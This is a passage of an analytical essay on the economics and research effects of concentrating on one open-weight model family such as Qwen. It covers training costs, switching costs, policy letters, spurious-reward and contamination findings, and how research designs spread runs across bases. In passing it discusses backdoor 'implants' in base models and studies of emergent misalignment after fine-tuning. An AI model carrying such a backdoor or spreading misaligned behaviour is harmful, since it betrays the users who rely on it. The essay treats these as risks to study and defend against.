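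A much lower figure, $5 million for DeepSeek V3, circulated widely in early 2025. The essay calls it misleading about what development really takes. A rough calculation shows how both numbers can be right. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text needs

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

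Assuming a GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the run takes 500,000 GPU-hours and costs $1 million. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would finish it in about two days. Most of a lab's budget therefore goes on other things, such as larger models, experiments and failed runs. Much of the cost also recurs, because a model family soon falls behind without new releases.

A publisher can launch a model family more cheaply by starting from another company's weights, as NVIDIA did for many Nemotron models, or by distilling another company's model, which Anthropic describes as much more compute-efficient than training from scratch. But both methods can carry over the original model's faults, so the cheapest new families are likely to add the least protection against shared failures.

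### What a second family costs its users

For a user who adopts an existing family, the bill consists mostly of repeated work:

- The software company has to train a new adapter, and its memory costs may rise too. Ten adapters can share one 16-gigabyte copy of an 8-billion-weight base, but if five of them move to another base of that size, the company needs two copies.
- Someone has to compare the candidates. The Mastercard team used about 657 GPU-hours for 23 fine-tuning runs and their evaluation, all on one desktop workstation. At $2 an hour that would be about $1,300, probably less than the staff time.
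- Prompts may need rewriting. Gemma 3 4B did better with a long prompt that spelled out the output format, and Qwen 3.5 4B with a shorter one. Gemma trailed by 0.4 points when each had its better prompt, but by 1.2 when both had the short one. An owner who tests a new family with the old prompts may overestimate the gap.
- The serving software may not suit the new model. After the team moved its models to a managed service, Aya lost 2.7 to 5.1 points, while no Gemma or Qwen model lost more than 1.1.
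- Licenses differ. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under a standard permissive license. Llama 4's license requires derivatives to carry "Llama" in their names, and the terms for Gemma 1 to 3 let Google restrict use remotely.

A less popular family probably also has fewer guides, ready-made quantized copies and users who have already run into the same bug. The disadvantage seems small for training software, since both fine-tuning studies used LLaMA-Factory, a free tool that supports more than 100 models and usually adds new ones on the day of release. Huang and colleagues at Mastercard note that managed services are slower to support new models.

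These are mostly one-time costs. Running two models on every request and comparing their actions is an ongoing cost, since it roughly doubles the computation. The hospital could limit this by using the second model only for risky actions, such as opening a patient's record.

### When everyone picks the best option

Users would lose little by switching, yet they still concentrate on one model family. Lambert and Brand suggest that people default to the best model, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption. Users as a group can end up worse off even though each person's choice is sensible.

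Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a result of this kind in 2021 for firms that rank the same job applicants. Each firm can use its own evaluators or a more accurate algorithm that its rivals also use. In a simplified version, two firms each hire one person, in random order, from a pool that contains one outstanding applicant. A firm's own evaluators rank her first 50% of the time, and the shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. Otherwise, they rank her last. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

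| The firm's method | Rival uses its own interviewers | Rival uses the shared software |
|---|---|---|
| Own interviewers | 37.5% | 32.5% |
| Shared software | 52.5% | 35% |

Each firm does better with the software whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, and each has a 35% chance of hiring her. If both had kept their interviewers, each would have had a 37.5% chance. Firms that share software overlook the same applicants, but separate interviewers make different mistakes, so the second firm can hire an applicant the first overlooked.

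The assumption that everyone takes the most accurate option fits the choice of a base model well. The assumption about errors fits less well, because different model families share many mistakes and fine-tuning makes derivatives of one base differ. The assumption of rivalry doesn't fit at all, because two hospitals' chatbots are not competing for a single right answer. If one base is right 70% of the time and another 50%, both hospitals get more right answers by using the better one.

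For base models, the harm to others more likely comes from attackers who prefer large targets. Suppose there are two families, and each family's chance of carrying an implant is 10% times its share of users, as in the earlier model of such attackers. An implant costs each affected user $100,000, and the better base is worth $5,000 more to each user than the other. The table shows the average expected loss from implants minus the average gain from the better base.

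| How users choose | Share on the better base | Average net loss per user |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the risk | 100% | $5,000 |
| Each weighs only their own risk | 75% | $2,500 |
| They coordinate for the lowest total loss | 62.5% | $2,188 |
| Someone imposes an even split | 50% | $2,500 |

Users who weigh their own risk leave the larger family until its extra danger cancels its extra value, which happens when its share falls to 75%. That share is still too high for the group, because each additional user makes the family a more attractive target, which raises the risk for everyone else in it. Getting users to take their own risk into account saves $2,500 per user. Coordinating their choices saves only about $312 more per user, and an even split loses all of that additional saving.

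The dollar amounts are invented. In practice, users can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured, so many probably choose as in the top row. If so, better information about base models might be more useful than rules about which ones to use.

### Who wants to pay for alternatives

The ATOM Project calls for the United States to maintain at least one open-model lab with 10,000 or more GPUs, and preferably several. It argues mainly from research leadership, but also mentions that fear of backdoors and insecure code has slowed the adoption of Chinese models in some sectors. It warns against spreading the money over many small projects, because none of them could build a leading model. That advice also suits the goal of limiting damage from common-mode failures, though several American labs would still be under one government.

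Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) has many signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. It calls on policymakers to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It doesn't ask for money to build new base families. Shared datasets would make new families cheaper to build, but they could also put the same poisoned text into several of them.

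The letter warns that a few closed models create single points of failure. It doesn't discuss the similar concern raised by an open family behind 69% of new derivatives, though it concedes that modified versions of open models are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories also have commercial interests. Fortune (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase chip sales for companies such as Nvidia.

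The letter appeared during a debate about banning American companies from using Chinese models. Michele Catasta, head of AI at the coding company Replit, which signed the letter, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. Mozilla reports that Washington had decided against a ban by September. A ban might have increased the measured diversity of American users' choices. If Qwen's 69% share had moved to three other families in proportion to their shares of 11, 10 and 10%, H would have fallen from 0.51 to 0.33. But users could instead have concentrated on one new leading family, and they would have lost Chinese models as a backup against an order from their own government.

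Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, also opposes a ban. It agrees that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. It wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A capability threshold would probably exempt the small models that most derivatives are built on.

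Many companies seem to care mainly about price. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), the head of the software company Kong said that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship models were "too expensive". Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, said that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost. Both were comparing open models with closed ones, and a company that switches for this reason has no particular reason to avoid the most popular open family. The Mastercard team chose among families by accuracy, speed and behavior in service. It also saw a security advantage in having only a small set of vetted models in production, much as defenders of a single well-maintained operating system did twenty years ago.

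Some alternatives are appearing anyway. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reports that Cohere presented its open Command A+ as an alternative at a time when Chinese models dominate. Amazon released Ergo in December 2026.

Whether such families last may depend on revenue. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert says the long-term course of open models is more a question of economics than of ability. For example, a hospital can protect itself by keeping a tested Gemma chatbot in reserve, but it can download the weights for free, so Google earns nothing from that protection.

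## What would base diversity do to the comparability of research?

Researchers, like developers, concentrate on one family. About half of the papers that use a single open-weight family use Qwen. A shared base makes results easier to compare, but researchers may also credit a method with an effect that occurs only on that base. In the best-documented case, random rewards improved Qwen's mathematics scores but did little for other families.

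### What a shared base makes possible

Suppose one team's training method brings a Llama model to 60% on a mathematics test, and another team's method brings a Qwen model to 70%. The ten points could come from the methods or from the models. Each score is roughly a sum of four parts:

score = base + method + (method × base) + chance

The first part is how good the starting model was. If both teams start from the same weights, it cancels when they subtract one score from the other. The third part is how much better or worse a method works on this base than on others. It doesn't cancel, and a study of one base can't detect it.

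Shared weights also let people reuse one another's work, such as adapters. The survival-rate test suggested earlier needs a base with thousands of published fine-tunes.

Interpretability research depends on shared weights even more. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) took a model that another team had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and copied its internal activity, layer by layer, into the original to see which layers restored the trained model's correct answers. This works because the two models have the same layers and started from the same weights. The layers of a Qwen model and a Llama model wouldn't correspond.

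### Random rewards on ten models

The other team, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), tested in *Spurious Rewards* how much a popular training method depends on its reward. In this kind of reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it isn't. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Shao and colleagues replaced the correctness check with worse and worse substitutes and kept everything else the same.

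They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models, two general Qwen2.5 models, four Llama 3 models and two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. The main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.4% on it before this training.

| What earned a reward | Gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
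| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. The Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues also retested two recently published methods on all ten models. One trains on a single example, and the other rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer. Both worked consistently on Qwen but often did nothing for the other families. A researcher who tested only on Qwen would have credited the gains entirely to the methods rather than partly to the base model.

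Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to 90% or more. To check whether the code caused the improvement, the team made models without this training begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

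| Model | Change, in points | MATH-500 score with the Python opening | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | +24.2 | 60.4% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +15.0 | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +10.0 | 13.0% | 3.0% |
| OLMo2-7B | −1.2 | 7.8% | 9.0% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | −2.8 | 18.6% | 21.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.4 | 22.2% | 41.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | −21.6 | 15.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | −28.6 | 8.2% | 36.8% |

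The same sentence raised one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score by 15 points and lowered another's by 19. A second base from the same family can therefore be a real test of a method, though it can't replace a base from another publisher.

### Memorized test questions

Qwen's training data also included many of the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly.

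The team then generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers and repeated the training on those. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. Wu and colleagues conclude that leaked test questions were the main reason for the gains on MATH-500.

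The original experiments contain a similar hint. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, while correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate all the models' training data, the substitutes for correct rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Some of the measured gain came from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse when testers put questions in the official chat format. Shao's team shows on its project page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, that one prompt adds 19.4 points on MATH-500 over Qwen's default prompt without any training, nearly as much as training with random rewards added.

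Yan and colleagues found that layers 18 to 20 of the trained model appear to trigger recall of a memorized answer, and they could strengthen or weaken the effect by adjusting particular neurons there. They found no such memorization in Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-2-7B, but the newer Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern as Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Contamination may have affected other conclusions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. A study of Qwen alone would suggest that reward checkers can make many errors without much harm to training. But Qwen2.5-7B also completes 21% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem, so memory may account for some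 of its tolerance.

### Gains without leaked answers

Leaked test questions do not fully explain the gains from random rewards, though the first attempt to show this was weak. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, obtained such gains on a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In one run, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps before training broke down. They argue that stronger models benefit more, whether or not they have seen the test. But they note that this model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500.

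Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) have better evidence in *Probe with Participation Trophies* because they used newly generated problems and OLMo 2, whose publisher also releases snapshots from different points in training. They replaced the training questions with random tokens, so the model had no problem to solve or answer to remember. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They report the same pattern for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

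These gains were erratic. In another experiment, they trained two OLMo 2 snapshots on identical answers with identical random rewards. One snapshot came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after another five billion tokens of more selective text. When the earlier snapshot wrote the answers, the later one gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 0.6. Nearly all of the later snapshot's average gain came from its best run, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. Its other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average.

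The teams also disagree about why random rewards have any effect. The increases and decreases they cause in a token's probability should cancel out, but the algorithm limits how far one update can change that probability, usually to 20% either way. Wu and colleagues explain that a token at 0.5 is stopped at 0.6, while a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never holds it back. Shao and colleagues argue that this uneven effect strengthens habits the model already has. But Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often improved with the limit switched off and could fall with it on.

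This dispute shows how a common base helps researchers compare results. Both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, so neither the model nor the training questions can explain why they disagree. The remaining explanations are software, prompts and chance, which are much easier to check.

### Safety results on one family

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measures emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behavior beyond a narrow training topic, in three models apparently fine-tuned from the same base. On 168 prompts outside their training topics, the model trained on medical material gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 27.3% for sports and 34.5% for finance. With a shared base, the higher rate for finance suggests an effect of the training data, but with only one model per topic, it could also be chance.

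Comparing model families is harder. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mainly Qwen2.5 models and a few of Microsoft's Phi-4 models. In most cases, a model became more misaligned the better it had learned the narrow training data. If a Qwen and a Gemma model are trained on the same harmful examples with the same settings and Gemma comes out safer, Gemma may be less prone to misalignment, or it may have learned the examples less well. A fair comparison would train both models until they fit the examples equally well.

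A short list of questions could also easily favor one model family. Zhang and colleagues mention harmlessness scores that range from 73 to 99 depending on the question. Neither study establishes how much emergent misalignment differs between Qwen, Gemma and other families.

Much of the evidence on implants has the same limitation, since Zhan, Huang, Hu and their colleagues all used Qwen models or Qwen's architecture. An implant could survive fine-tuning much better or worse in Gemma or Llama. If hospitals used a wider range of model families, more of them would be using models about which these experiments provide little evidence.

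### Twenty runs on one base, or five on each of four

Suppose a method's true effect varies between bases with a standard deviation of 5 points, and repeated runs on one base vary with a standard deviation of 2. A team that makes n runs on each of B bases can estimate the average effect across bases with a standard error of

√(5²/B + 2²/(B × n))

| Design | Total runs | Standard error across bases |
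|---|---|---|
| 20 runs on one base | 20 | √(25 + 0.2) ≈ 5.0 |
| 5 runs on each of four bases | 20 | √(6.25 + 0.2) ≈ 2.5 |
| 1 run on each of four bases | 4 | √(6.25 + 1) ≈ 2.7 |
| 1 run on each of 20 bases | 20 | √(1.25 + 0.2) ≈ 1.2 |

Four runs on four bases are more informative here than twenty runs on one. The team with one base wouldn't notice this, because it sees only the variation between its own runs. It would calculate a standard error of 2/√20, or 0.45 points, which is correct for that base but far too small for a claim about language models in general.

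Four bases are still too few to measure a typical improvement of two or three points. The team has to estimate the spread between bases from only four values, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 8 points either way. A panel of four can, however, expose a method that works on only one base.

The spread can also be much larger than 5 points. In the Python experiment, the changes for the eight models have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so the standard error with four bases would be more than 9 points. This is an extreme case, since the researchers chose the sentence to suit Qwen2.5-Math. Random-reward training also varies by far more than 2 points from run to run.

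The formula assumes that the bases are a fair sample of those the team wants to draw conclusions about. Four Qwen models aren't a fair sample of all open-weight models. If shared weights or training data made the effects on four bases correlate at 0.5, the standard error would be 4.0 instead of 2.5.

The average effect may not be the most useful number for a hospital that runs Gemma. Even if the team knew the average exactly, the effect on Gemma would typically differ from it by about 5 points, so the hospital would learn more from a few runs on Gemma.

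### A small panel of reference bases

A reasonable compromise is for researchers to test on the same few bases, such as one each from Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Olmo. They could then compare two methods on each base and use the differences between bases to judge how far a result generalizes. Companies could still use whatever models they liked.

At least one of the base models should have open training data, so that researchers can search it for test questions. *Olmo 3* (2025) offers its base for this purpose, along with about 13,300 mathematics problems that its developers checked for overlap with both the training data and the tests. When they trained the base with random rewards, it gained nothing on their benchmarks, which they take as evidence that no test questions had leaked. Training with random rewards gives erratic results, so a few runs without gains are only moderate evidence.

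A team that already planned twenty runs can spread them over four bases of similar size without using more compute. A team that could afford only one run would have to pay four times as much to cover all four bases. One pass of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning took five machines seven days. At eight GPUs per machine and $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $13,000, or $54,000 for four bases. Adapters and short fine-tuning runs cost far less.

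Researchers would also have to tune their methods for each base, a less visible burden. The Olmo developers found that simple prompts worked much better than standard chat formats when they trained a raw model, and Qwen's raw models also do worse in their official format. If a team adjusts its method on Qwen and copies the settings to the other three bases, a poor result may only mean that the settings don't suit them. Interpretability work would also take more effort, since a finding about layers 18 to 20 of one model has to be established again in every other.

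Some research teams already recommend or follow parts of this approach, though it is not a conference rule. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing methods on diverse model families and including random or wrong rewards as a control, and the Olmo 3 developers ran such a control. Wu and colleagues recommend uncontaminated tests and, where feasible, several model series.

Researchers may be forming something like a panel of models by habit. Shao et al., Yan et al. and Mao et al. all used models from three publishers, namely Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-2-7B and at least one Qwen model. But the Llama and OLMo models date from 2024, and results on them may not hold for newer ones. Researchers could replace one model at a time and test on both the old and the new one for a while, so that later results remain comparable with earlier ones.
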